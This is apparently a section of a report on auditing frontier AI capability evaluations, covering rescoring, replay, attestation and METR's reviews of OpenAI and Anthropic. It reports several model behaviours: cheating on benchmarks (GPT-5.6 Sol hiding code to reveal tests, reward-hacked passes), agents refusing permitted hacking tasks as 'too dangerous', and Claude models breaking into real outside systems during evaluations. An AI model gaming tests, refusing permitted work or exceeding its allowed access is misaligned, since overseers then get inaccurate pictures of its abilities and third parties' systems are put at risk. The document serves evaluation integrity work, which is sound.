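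The developer should also check that the stored parts still work. Once a year, it could restore the checkpoint and environment, run a few dozen harmless tasks and compare the results with those it saved when it made the archive. If the old software no longer starts, engineers who remember the original set-up may still be on staff to repair it.

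## Checking stored transcripts: recalculation, rescoring and replay

Of the records a developer should keep, transcripts are the easiest to store. They are mostly text, which takes up little space and stays readable long after the software that produced it has stopped working. With the transcripts and the verdict on each attempt, an auditor can check much of a recorded score without running the model again.

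The auditor can work backwards from the score. In recalculation, the auditor recomputes the score from the stored verdicts, and in rescoring, judges each attempt again from its transcript. In replay, the auditor feeds the transcripts back through the model to test whether it could have written them. Two other methods, attested runs and cryptographic proofs, tie a result to a model while the test is running, so the developer has to set them up beforehand.

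| Method | What it needs | Errors it can catch | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalculation | The verdict on every attempt and the formula | Faulty arithmetic, formulas or analysis software | Wrong verdicts |
| Rescoring | Full transcripts, the tasks and the marking rules | Successes gained by cheating; correct answers marked wrong | What the model would have done without a refusal or a cut-off |
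| Replay | Transcripts, weights, seed and exact settings | The wrong model, hidden compression, wrong settings, invented answers | False tool results; a weak harness |
| Attested run | Protected hardware during the original test | A swapped model or test; an altered score | Flaws in the test itself |
| Cryptographic proof | A proof generated alongside the output | Any departure from the stated computation | Flaws in the test itself |

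None of the five can reveal a run that left no record.

### A mistake in METR's curve fitting

METR's best-known measure of ability is the time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which a model is expected to succeed with a given reliability. A model's chance of success can still differ widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5, for example, had a 50 per cent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third and sometimes solved the rest.

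To estimate the horizon, METR has the model attempt about 230 tasks several times each, marks every attempt as a pass or a fail, and fits a logistic curve:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵝ)

Here *p* is the predicted chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the 50 per cent horizon (the value of *t* at which *p* is one half), and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80 per cent horizon is *h* × 0.25^(1/β). For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the 50 per cent horizon was about 12 hours and the 80 per cent horizon about 70 minutes, which implies a β of about 0.6.

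The fitting program should choose the *h* and β that make the observed passes and fails most likely. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its program, which had also been subtracting a penalty equal to β². Statisticians often use such a penalty to prevent extreme estimates when data are scarce, but here it made every curve too flat. A strong model passes most of the tasks, so its curve falls to 50 per cent only near the longest ones, and flattening the curve moves that point to even longer tasks. The correction lowered recent models' 50 per cent horizons by up to 20 per cent.

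Rerunning the models would have left this mistake in place, because the new passes and fails would have gone through the same program. More runs would only have made the inflated figure more precise. An auditor could have found the mistake by recalculating the figure from the stored results, but only by writing the fit independently from the stated formula or noticing the penalty in the code. Running METR's program on the stored results would have produced the same wrong figure. METR publishes its analysis code and raw data, so outsiders can do all of this.

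Recalculation also shows how much a figure depends on debatable choices. The table gives METR's results for Opus 4.6, which were more sensitive to these choices than other models' results because Opus 4.6 was close to the limit of what the tasks could measure.

| Analysis | 50 per cent horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's corrected method | 12 hours |
| Other reasonable curve shapes | Down to about 8 hours |
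| Adjusting for errors in the estimated task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Leaving out the tasks that are public | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Both of the last two changes | 5 hours 20 minutes |

These changes are reasonable alternatives rather than corrections of mistakes. METR finds that estimates from such alternatives generally stay within its confidence intervals, which often run from half the estimate to double it. But a developer that chose its analysis after seeing the results could truthfully tell investors 12 hours and a regulator about 5 hours, based on the same verdicts. An auditor should therefore find out when the developer chose the analysis, and compare the whole range of estimates with the threshold.

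Failing easy tasks can also raise a model's time horizon on METR's curve. When METR altered Opus 4.6's results so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50 per cent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Without the failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve was steeper and reached 50 per cent at a shorter task length. A scorer that wrongly fails a few trivial attempts can therefore make a strong model look more capable.

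### Rescoring successful attempts

METR's first estimate for GPT-5.4 was flawed because some verdicts counted shortcuts as successes, though the calculation itself may have been sound. Removing those verdicts cut the estimate from about 13 hours to 6.

METR finds such attempts by having language models and keyword searches flag suspicious transcripts, while staff flag others by hand. Several people then review the flagged attempts and decide whether to change the verdicts. It can be hard to decide how to score them. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating included hiding code in its interim submissions to reveal the tests it would face. METR's estimate for the model was 11 hours when cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours when it counted as success. Leaving those attempts out gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours because several of the most informative long tasks then had no results.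 METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

Counting a cheating attempt as a failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly. The transcript contains no honest attempt, so it cannot be used to check this assumption. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026), from Scale AI, a company that builds tests and training data for AI, provides some indirect evidence. The researchers had language models re-judge 3,810 stored successes from five agent tests. They recorded a violation only if the transcript showed a way around the test, a deliberate choice to use it and a connection with the grade. On the coding test SWE-Bench Pro, a common violation was finding the reference solution in a project's version history.

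Anthropic's Fable 5 had violations on 36 of 49 tasks in that comparison. Its successor, Fable 5.1, passed 13 fewer tasks, and Fable 5 had cheated on 12 of those. This fits the assumption that a model cheats where it would otherwise fail. The results for OpenAI's models are evidence against it. GPT-5.6 Sol had violations on 71 of 104 tasks and GPT-6 Astra had none, yet Astra passed only 8 fewer tasks. Evidently, a somewhat better model could pass without cheating most of the tasks that Sol passed by cheating. Luo and colleagues caution that the set-ups differed between models.

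An auditor of a safety claim should therefore be wary of disqualified successes, since each one lowers the score. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) sensibly requires an audit to establish what the test left exposed, how the agent used it and how that affected the score. An exposed answer file is no reason to disqualify a success if the agent never opened it. OpenAI asks outside evaluators to report which successes they disqualified, why, and how much the result depends on that decision. It would be reasonable for evaluators to ask the same of OpenAI. If the disqualified tasks could move the score past the threshold, the auditor needs new attempts with the loophole closed.

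### Reading the failures

Luo and colleagues looked only at successes, so they could only find scores that were too high. Failures matter more for a safety claim. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, a case study of 6,390 transcripts, found refusals and faulty tool use, either of which can make a capable model fail.

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide by researchers from AISI, CAISI, METR and other organisations, describes how to search for such problems. It uses a set of hacking tasks on which models scored unexpectedly low. Reading a few transcripts showed that some agents had declined key steps as "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. A search for the words "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found a few more cases but missed others, because models refuse in many ways. The guide therefore moves on to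 scanners that use a language model, and people then have to validate these scanners.

Rescoring can fully correct only some of these failures. If the transcript contains a correct answer that the scorer misread, the auditor can change the verdict. If the model refused or ran out of tokens, the auditor knows that the failure is uninformative but not whether the model would otherwise have succeeded. If 20 of the 116 failures in the 200-task example were refusals, the score had the model not refused could be anywhere from 42 to 52 per cent, which includes the 50 per cent threshold. Only new attempts on those 20 tasks could narrow the range.

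Dubois and colleagues recommend reading attempts that ended close to a token limit, successes that took suspiciously few steps, and failures on easy tasks by models that solved harder ones. They also suggest removing incomplete runs when preparing the data. That is sensible for a researcher, but an auditor should set those runs aside and ask why each one stopped, because a developer may have abandoned a run that was going badly.

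Small random samples often miss rare problems. CAISI searched logs from its own past evaluations, using a language model to find suspicious attempts and people to confirm them. In one hacking task, OpenAI's GPT-4o was supposed to exploit a specific software flaw to put a server into an endless loop. It flooded the server with random data instead, and the scorer recorded a success when the server stopped responding. On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI found that o4-mini had passed 5 of 498 tasks with code that satisfied the tests without properly fixing the fault. An auditor who read a random sample of 50 of those 498 transcripts would miss all five about 59 per cent of the time. CAISI recommends AI-based tools partly for this reason, though it acknowledges that its own tool may have missed cases.

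Some developers already search their own transcripts for cheating. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) says that the developer of two coding models ran an AI judge over all the evaluation runs in the report, reviewed the results by hand and found no significant cheating. The judge looked for particular ways of cheating, such as copying a solution from version history or the web. An auditor with the same transcripts could search for others, which would cost much less than repeating the runs.

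### When scorers disagree

A second scorer will not always agree with the first. Two members of Luo and colleagues' team independently judged whether 39 successes were legitimate and agreed on 34, or 87 per cent. But most attempts fell into one category, so chance alone would have produced agreement about 83 per cent of the time. In every disagreement, the same person was the harsher judge. The AI judges matched the human verdict in all 31 cases where the two people agreed on a more detailed, three-way label, but those were presumably the clearer cases.

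Luo and colleagues used a second AI judge to challenge each of the first judge's verdicts, and another model to decide when the two disagreed. This changed the verdict in 7.9 per cent of cases. If a second review changed the same share of the 84 successes in the 200-task example, it would remove 6 or 7 of them and lower the score from 42 to about 39 per cent. That drop is as large as many of the differences an auditor would rerun the test to find.

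*Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) uses model judges to score how agents carry out research, based on their stored records. The median difference between two scores of the same record was 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the same judge gave both, and 0.08 when different models did. An auditor who switches to a new judge should therefore first have the developer's original judge rescore the transcripts, if it is still available, to see how much of any difference in scores is random.

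Disagreements are easier to handle when the marking rule depends on what the agent did rather than what it may have thought. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of long engineering tasks, counts an agent as trying to exploit the test only if its commands themselves reveal that purpose. The agent's written reasoning can support that finding but is never required, because models reveal very different amounts of it. AI reviewers read every attempt, people checked every finding, and the researchers published 11 borderline cases they had decided not to count, so readers who disagree can count them.

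An auditor could apply the same approach to failures. Two people would score a sample without seeing the developer's verdicts, then report one score that counts every doubtful case as a success and another that counts them all as failures. If both scores are below the threshold, the disagreement does not affect the decision.

### Replaying a transcript through the model

Rescoring assumes that the tested model wrote the stored text. The assumption fails if the developer mixed up two checkpoints, served a compressed copy by mistake or edited the transcripts. Comparing the stored text with the output of a rerun helps little, because a single rounding difference can lead the same model to produce different text.

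In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues introduced Token-DiFR (Token-Divergence-From-Reference), which avoids this problem. It relies on how software picks each token. The model gives every candidate token a raw score, or logit. In a common sampling method, the software multiplies a random number for each candidate by the temperature, adds the result to that candidate's logit and picks the candidate with the highest total. An auditor who has the seed can reconstruct the random numbers.

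The auditor feeds the whole transcript through a trusted copy of the model in one forward pass, which produces the logits for every position. At each position, the auditor adds the reconstructed random numbers to the logits and finds the highest total. The score of the token in the transcript is that highest total minus the token's own total.

Suppose the total is 3.5 for "have" and 3.4 for "know". If the transcript contains "have", the score is zero. If it contains "know", the score is 0.1, which rounding could easily explain. A token with a total of −4 would score 7.5, which rounding could not explain. The auditor then moves to the next position, keeping whichever token the transcript contains, so one small difference does not spoil the rest of the comparison.

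A single token is weak evidence, so the auditor averages the scores over many. To set the threshold for a suspicious average, the auditor first calculates the average for honest runs, ideally on the various chips and server arrangements that the developer might legitimately have used. Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on three open models with 8 to 30 billion weights. When the settings were right, over 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly. They could detect 4-bit compression, a severe form, almost without error from 300 tokens.

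Subtler changes took more text to detect, because a slightly misconfigured model still produces more than 95 per cent of the same tokens. Detecting a compressed cache (the server's memory of earlier text) typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. On the largest model, the standard version of the test could reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0 when the auditor's hardware matched the developer's, but not when the honest runs came from different types of chip.

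An auditor also has to decide which set-ups count as honest. One widely used program for running models differed from the reference about as much as the compressed cache did, so Karvonen and colleagues left it out of their main comparison. An auditor who accepted that program as honest would be less able to detect compression.

Replay is often three to five times faster than generating the text again, because a model writes tokens one after another but can read many in parallel. The auditor may not need to replay every token. Karvonen and colleagues consider 5,000 to 10,000 tokens enough for most purposes, which is fewer than an agent might write in one long coding attempt.

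Replaying a small sample of transcripts is enough only for faults that affect the whole run. If a developer had falsified 5 of 200 transcripts, an auditor who replayed 50 at random would have about a 77 per cent chance of including at least one of the five. An auditor can also replay only part of a transcript. In *Tractable Asymmetric Verification for Large Language Models via Deterministic Replicability*, Chong, Ohsaki and Ng (2025) regenerated only the last 50 tokens of a 792-token answer, which was 12 times faster than regenerating all of it. Their method requires the regenerated text to match the original exactly, so it works only on identical hardware and software.

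Token-DiFR needs the model's weights, the exact sampling code and settings, and, unless the temperature is zero, the seed. Outsiders need the developer's help to use it on a closed model, and nobody can use it if the developer has deleted the checkpoint. Without the seed, an auditor can still measure how likely the model was to write the recorded tokens. However, detecting some faults this way takes roughly five to ten times as much text, and a dishonest developer can defeat the check by adjusting the temperature of a compressed model until the average likelihood looks right.

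Comparing only the meaning of answers is weaker still. Alimoğlu (2026), in *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification*, ran a model again on the same input and accepted the recorded answer if the new ones were similar enough in meaning. With five new answers, this check accepted fabricated answers in 27 of 29 trials. Collecting more answers did not help, because a plausible fabrication is similar to what the model would write. A similarity threshold set for each case caught 19 of the 29.

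For agent tests, replay has an advantage that Karvonen and colleagues do not discuss. The auditor does not need to rebuild the environment, because the transcript already contains whatever each website or program returned. But the auditor has to trust that those results are genuine. If a developer inserted a false error message and then let the real model continue, every token the model wrote would still pass the replay check. To check the tool results, the auditor would need separate records from the test machines.

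### Attested runs in protected hardware

A developer can avoid some of these doubts by running the original test inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a computer whose memory stays encrypted, so even the machine's owner cannot read or change what happens there. The chip can also sign a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the software running inside.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses this to test a secret model with secret questions. The protected environment starts from published software, and the chip attests to it. After both parties check the attestation, the developer uploads the encrypted weights and the auditor uploads the encrypted test. The environment runs the test and calculates the score. The chip then signs a statement linking the score to digital fingerprints of the model, the test code and the questions,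 and the environment publishes the statement in a public log. The developer never sees the questions, and the auditor never sees the weights. Customers can later check that the model they are using matches the fingerprint in the log.

The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, compressed to 4 bits so that it would fit. It generated 1.84 tokens a second at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with 202 tokens a second at $0.12 for the uncompressed model on an ordinary graphics chip. Most of this 48-fold cost difference came from using a general-purpose processor; the protection itself roughly doubled the cost. Delay would be a bigger problem than cost, because answering 198 science questions at 27,000 tokens each would take one machine 34 days but cost only about $310.

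In the prototype, compression also lowered the share of general-knowledge questions answered correctly from 58.9 to 51.4 per cent. An attestation can prove that the lower score is authentic and that the compressed copy came from the original weights, but the score still doesn't accurately represent the full model. Schnabl and colleagues expect graphics chips with built-in protection to remove the need for compression on small models and cut the overhead to about five times normal. At the time, however, that protection did not extend across several chips, as the largest models would require.

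Everyone involved also has to trust the hardware maker, which in the prototype was Amazon. Researchers have found ways to attack such environments. Because the system releases only one overall score, nobody can recalculate it or rescore the answers. A developer could fix this by having the chip also sign a fingerprint of the transcripts, and by storing the transcripts for the auditor.

### Cryptographic proofs

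Cryptographic proofs remove the need to trust a hardware maker. The developer publishes a fingerprint of the weights, and each output comes with a mathematical proof that those weights produced it. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights. In principle, this is the strongest evidence available that a particular model produced a particular text.

Generating the proofs is far too slow for evaluations. The software has to translate every multiplication and addition in the model into a form the proof system can handle, and a large model performs billions of them for each token. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system called zkLLM that takes 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights. At one pass per token, proving a 2,000-token answer would take about 19 days, and a 15,000-token coding attempt more than four months.

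There was still no sign of a breakthrough by January 2026. In *EigenAI*, published that month, Ribeiro Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026) put the time for one pass through a large model at minutes to hours. They have an interest in the comparison because they offer an alternative. Their system runs the model on one fixed type of chip with software that always gives identical results, and signs a receipt for each request and answer. Anyone who doubts an answer can have others repeat the computation in protected hardware and compare the bytes. This takes little extra work until someone raises a challenge, but the check then has all the requirements of an exact rerun. For most capability evaluations, replaying a sample of transcripts is more practical.

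### Runs that nobody recorded

Recalculation, rescoring and replay would not detect a developer who ran the 200-task test six times and kept only the lowest score, because the arithmetic would be right, the verdicts fair and the transcripts genuine. Attestation might not help either. Schnabl and colleagues do not try to prevent attacks that only shut the system down, so a developer could stop a run that was going badly. It could also try out the test elsewhere first.

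An incomplete record of a single run can also hide cheating. *Open-Endedness Bench* checked its method against 90 runs in which auditors had already ruled on whether the agent cheated. The method caught 10 of the 11 cheating runs. Its judge missed the other because the record did not include the script that prepared the agent's training data.

Linking records helps protect against later deletion. In Alimoğlu's system, each record includes a fingerprint of the one before it, and a public ledger rejects any record that does not extend the chain. But the person keeping the records can still withhold an unpublished result or describe one run as two. Alimoğlu concludes that preventing the second problem requires a signature from whoever ordered the run. An auditor could provide this by issuing a signed number before each run starts and requiring the developer to account for every number, including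 those of failed and abandoned runs.

*Does the way we write a theory change the program* (Panossian, 2026) shows how far one researcher can go to make the number of runs checkable. The study tested whether a text's layout affects the programs that language models write from it. Panossian fixed all 320 requests in advance and sealed the plan with independent timestamps. The random assignments came from a number that NIST published only afterwards, so nobody could choose a convenient one. For each request, Panossian also retrieved the model provider's record of what it had received. Even so, a counter showed that three processing steps had run twice. The cause was harmless (a local check had timed out), but the repeats violated the plan, and Panossian reported them.

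A developer could take its seeds from a public random number in the same way, which would prevent it from trying 20 seeds and keeping the worst result. The developer could still run the whole test privately before registering anything. To check for that, the auditor has to examine records that the evaluation team does not control, such as the model server's request logs and the charges for computing time. Six runs of the 200-task test would cost $12,000 instead of $2,000, a difference that should stand out in records of the evaluation team's usage but would be too small to notice in the whole company's accounts.

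## External reviews that inspected evaluations without rerunning them

An auditor needs access to the developer's systems to search server logs and computing bills for unrecorded runs, and outside reviewers have only recently begun to get that access. Before 2026 they worked mostly from the drafts, transcripts and answers that a developer chose to send them. METR's published reviews show how much a reviewer can learn from that material.

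### OpenAI's fine-tuning tests on gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tried to make the model as dangerous as it could. OpenAI's researchers point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) that earlier evaluations of open models had studied only the released version, although an attacker can train the weights further. They trained one version of the model on biology and web browsing and another on hacking exercises, and rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that neither version reached the "High" threshold in the company's safety framework.

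Few outsiders could have repeated this experiment, so OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the method. According to OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss, they received a draft of the paper, unpublished details of the training data and harness, and a one-hour question session with the paper's authors. The process took several weeks, and OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days. METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea.

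The reviewers also received transcripts, but these came from an earlier trial of the method on a different model, o4-mini (METR, 2025). OpenAI ran the experiments on gpt-oss-120b after receiving the recommendations, so the review could still improve the test. The Frontier Model Forum considers such reviews most valuable while the design can still change. But METR checked the outcome mainly by reading the published paper, so its review is weak evidence that OpenAI recorded the final scores correctly.

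The three reviewers made 22 recommendations and marked 12 as urgent. METR made 17 of the 22 and marked 6 as urgent. OpenAI acted on 11 of the 22, including 9 of the 12 urgent ones.

| METR's urgent recommendation | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Check ProtocolQA, a test of finding mistakes in laboratory protocols | Corrected a version that overstated performance, and reran all models on the new one |
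| Train the model on material closer to ProtocolQA | Added protocols into which another model, o3, had inserted errors |
| Show how scores change with more attempts | Published a plot |
| State what computing power, skills and data the attacker has | Defined these in the paper |
| Report refusals before and after fine-tuning | Published results for a version trained only to stop refusing |
| Publish clear criteria for "High" | Explained why it used ProtocolQA, but did not publish the criteria |

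METR counts the first five as carried out and the last as partly addressed. According to METR, OpenAI indicated that it had adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations, but METR's own table adds up to eight. OpenAI also describes adding plots for both biology and hacking, while METR found them for only one evaluation. These discrepancies are small, but an auditor should check that a developer has made a promised change before reporting it as made.

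OpenAI's earlier model o3 had beaten the expert baseline on all of the four biology tests except ProtocolQA, so a mistake in ProtocolQA could have affected whether OpenAI classified a model as High. Rerunning the old version of the test would have repeated its inflated scores.

OpenAI rejected three urgent recommendations from the group. One was to drop ProtocolQA from the criteria because it covers real laboratory work imperfectly. OpenAI thought the test provided a warning that no other test did. Another was to run a comparison with closed models and count their refusals as failures. OpenAI replied that closed models rarely refused its harmless stand-in tasks, so the comparison would reveal little.

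The third was to let the model make several attempts in every evaluation and keep the best one. OpenAI had tried this in some tests and expected little further gain. That expectation may well have been right, but the reviewers could not check it by reading, because OpenAI had not done the runs needed to test it.

METR had even less information about the decision. OpenAI told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or the procedure for registering them. METR suggests that developers give outside reviewers any updated thresholds before the evaluations begin.

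METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. It kept its conclusions but removed one passage at OpenAI's request. In discussing the missing criteria for "High", the passage compared the published paper with the earlier draft, which OpenAI regarded as confidential. Readers therefore lost some evidence of how OpenAI had responded to the one urgent recommendation that METR considered unfinished.

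### Anthropic's survey of 16 employees

In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating scientific research. The model did so well on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work that the tests could no longer rule out a dangerous level of ability, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at the company within three months, given modest improvements to its harness and tools.

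METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026, examined the questions in an employee survey and how the answers were handled. Rerunning the survey would have been little use, because the same employees would have had months more experience with the model and some had already discussed their answers with the company. METR worked on the review from 6 March to 27 April. It received the survey questions, summaries of the follow-up conversations, an internal review of the risk report and some results from Anthropic's monitoring for signs of faster research, and it could question Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel.

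Reading the questions was enough to reveal a serious flaw. The lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 1 per cent would have given the same answer as one who put it at 45 per cent. All 16 employees could have chosen it even if their average estimate was 40 per cent. METR recommended adding an option such as "less than 1 per cent" or letting people enter any figure.

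The wording may also have influenced the answers. Anthropic told employees in the survey's introduction that it would use the survey to help rule a higher capability level in or out, and the key question appeared in a table about abilities "we don't expect to see". METR was sceptical of such surveys generally, because its experiments with software developers suggested that people are poor judges of how AI affects their work.

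Five of the 16 employees initially gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more doubtful about the model on reflection. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, though it had only summaries of the conversations. Even if every conversation was fair, the follow-up could correct mistakes in only one direction, because an employee who had misread the question and given a reassuring answer would not have been contacted. A developer that rechecked only the successes in a capability evaluation would introduce the same bias.

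Anthropic's report stated that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. METR learned through correspondence that one participant had never directly answered the question, and objected that Anthropic had counted the missing response as a negative one. The accurate result was 15 answers below 50 per cent and one missing answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct this, and published one review of the original report and another that assumed the correction.

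METR found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate but agreed with its conclusion. It relied instead on its own evaluations of Opus 4.6 and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated any dangerous field of research. In terms of the auditing standard AS 2501, METR tested the company's process, found it weak, and then used an independent estimate and later events. Without this outside evidence, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic. A reviewer working before release would not have had the evidence from public use.

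In March, METR reviewed Anthropic's case that Opus 4.6 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe through sabotage. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of its report. Even so, METR acknowledged in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents or "dramatic new capability demonstrations".

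Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed the May review, but did neither. METR could tell the public that the review was under way, so readers could at least have noticed if it was never published. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but no veto.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR worked under a similar veto and from less evidence. Their October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied solely on Anthropic's internal risk report. They agreed that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. Their conclusion therefore depended heavily on capability evidence that they had seen only as Anthropic presented it.

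### Working inside the developer's offices

An evaluator on the premises can look things up without waiting for the developer to send them. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents. Charnock and colleagues describe this as the first embedded assessment of an advanced AI developer's internal systems. The employee had good access, but the findings were hard to share. According to METR (2026), Anthropic received a 26-page report, while only some METR staff received a redacted version.

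In the six-day Hugging Face investigation at OpenAI that summer, the evaluators had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Even with access to every transcript, an auditor still needs a way to check any program used to analyze them.

In October, Anthropic began a longer arrangement that, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), gives a METR team access like an employee's. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that the team works on company equipment and can use internal tools, but that Anthropic can still require some redactions.

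METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used a large amount of private data to examine how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing but cannot evaluate it.

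The private material affected what METR could conclude. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR used figures from that version to calculate that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Rerunning a benchmark would not have revealed that the public and private reports differed in confidence.

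### Seven things to test

None of these reviews set out to trace one capability score from the tested checkpoint to the release decision. To do that, an auditor would have to test each part of the evaluation pipeline.

| Part | Test | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Compare the fingerprint of the weights in the run log with the one in the release decision | The fingerprints differ, or the log has none |
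| Task version | Compare the prompts in the transcripts with the version of the tasks that the developer reported | Different wording, or corrections made after the run |
| Harness and budget | Read the settings that the software logged during the run | A lower token limit or fewer tools than the developer reported |
| Run log | Match the logged runs with the model server's requests and the computing charges | Requests that belong to no logged run |
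| Scorer | Give it answers already known to be right or wrong | It rejects a right answer or accepts a wrong one |
| Exclusions | List every task and attempt left out, with the date and reason, and recalculate the score with them included | Removals made after someone had seen the score |
| Decision | Compare the score with the threshold written down before the test | The threshold changed, or nobody wrote it down |

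The first test matters because an auditor may receive transcripts from a different model. The gpt-oss reviewers did, and OpenAI made this clear to them. A less careful developer could send a complete, genuine set of transcripts from the wrong checkpoint, and every later test would pass. If the weights still exist, replaying a few transcripts through the model is a stronger check than comparing labels.

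Even Anthropic's search for its own mistakes initially missed some transcripts. Claude models had broken into real outside systems during some hacking evaluations. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company first searched about 141,000 transcripts of evaluations in which the model might have reached the internet, and found three incidents. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that an initial scan flagged, and found no other case as serious.

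Anthropic itself disclosed the omission, and nothing suggests that it was deliberate. But a developer can omit transcripts without knowing it, so the auditor should build its own list from the server's records and compare it with the developer's.

A few dozen known answers may be enough to test the scorer. If the auditor writes 50 correct answers in the various forms a model might use, and the scorer accepts all of them, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that the scorer rejects fewer than 6 per cent of such answers. In the 200-task example, even a 6 per cent rejection rate would mean that the model had solved only about 5 more tasks than the 84 recorded, for a total of about 89, or 45 per cent. This holds only if the auditor's answers are as varied as the model's. The auditor also needs wrong answers that look right, to check whether the scorer accepts them.

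Excluding tasks can change a score even when the exclusions are legitimate. OpenAI's model card reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 62.4 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, using the 477 of 500 tasks that OpenAI had validated on its own machines. The score on the full set could have been anywhere from about 60 per cent, if the model had failed all 23 missing tasks, to about 64, if it had solved them all. An auditor can ignore that range if the threshold is 50, but needs to know why each task is missing if the threshold is 62.

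The last test is hard to apply when the developer relies on overall judgement. OpenAI told the gpt-oss reviewers that it decides whether a model is High through a "holistic process" that also considers threat models and available safeguards. An auditor can still ask for the written reasons and check that each figure in them matches the evaluation records. Even an accurate evaluation does little to support a decision that no result could have changed.

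### One task from prompt to reported figure

Suppose task 137 in the 200-task example asks the model to break into a practice server and report a code stored there. The developer's results file records a failure. Because the main worry is that the score is too low, the auditor samples from the 116 failures and picks this task at random.

The auditor first finds the request that opened the attempt in the model server's records. Its prompt matches the task file word for word, and the file has the version number given in the developer's report. The fingerprint of the weights matches the one in the release decision. The harness logged a limit of 2 million tokens, as reported, and the attempt used 1.1 million.

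Next the auditor reads the transcript. At step 58, the model opens a file on the practice server and finds the code K7-4419. It submits the sentence "The code is K7-4419." The answer key contains the same code, but the scorer accepts only the code by itself, so it records a zero.

The auditor traces that zero to the results file, where a script counts 84 successes, divides by 200 and reports 42 per cent. The release decision includes this figure and requires no further safeguards for the model because 42 per cent is below the threshold of 50. The arithmetic is correct, and the decision follows the policy.

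The auditor searches the final answers of all 116 failed attempts for the correct code and finds it in 18 of them, including task 137. The auditor then reads those transcripts and confirms that the model obtained each code by completing the task rather than through a shortcut. The corrected count is 102 out of 200, or 51 per cent. The developer's own policy required stronger safeguards for a model with that score. A faithful rerun would have used the same scorer and probably produced a score near 42 per cent again.

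The auditor was lucky to find the fault in the first transcript. Of the 116 failures, 18 were wrongly marked, so the chance of finding the fault by reading one transcript at random was only 16 per cent. The chance rises to 83 per cent with ten transcripts and 98 per cent with 20. At half an hour each and $100 an hour, reading 20 transcripts would cost $1,000, half the cost of rerunning all 200 tasks once at $10 per attempt.

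Tracing only the successes would have missed this fault, because all 84 were genuine. An auditor who starts from the results file also cannot find attempts that the developer left out of it. To find those, the auditor has to pick requests from the server's records and check that each one appears in the results or has a documented reason for its absence.

### A small rerun to check the inspection

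The auditor still does not know whether the pipeline works as its records suggest. Rerunning 20 tasks on the developer's machines, at a cost of about $200, would help by letting the auditor watch the pipeline run and compare what happened with what the software recorded. The rerun would be far too small to confirm a score.

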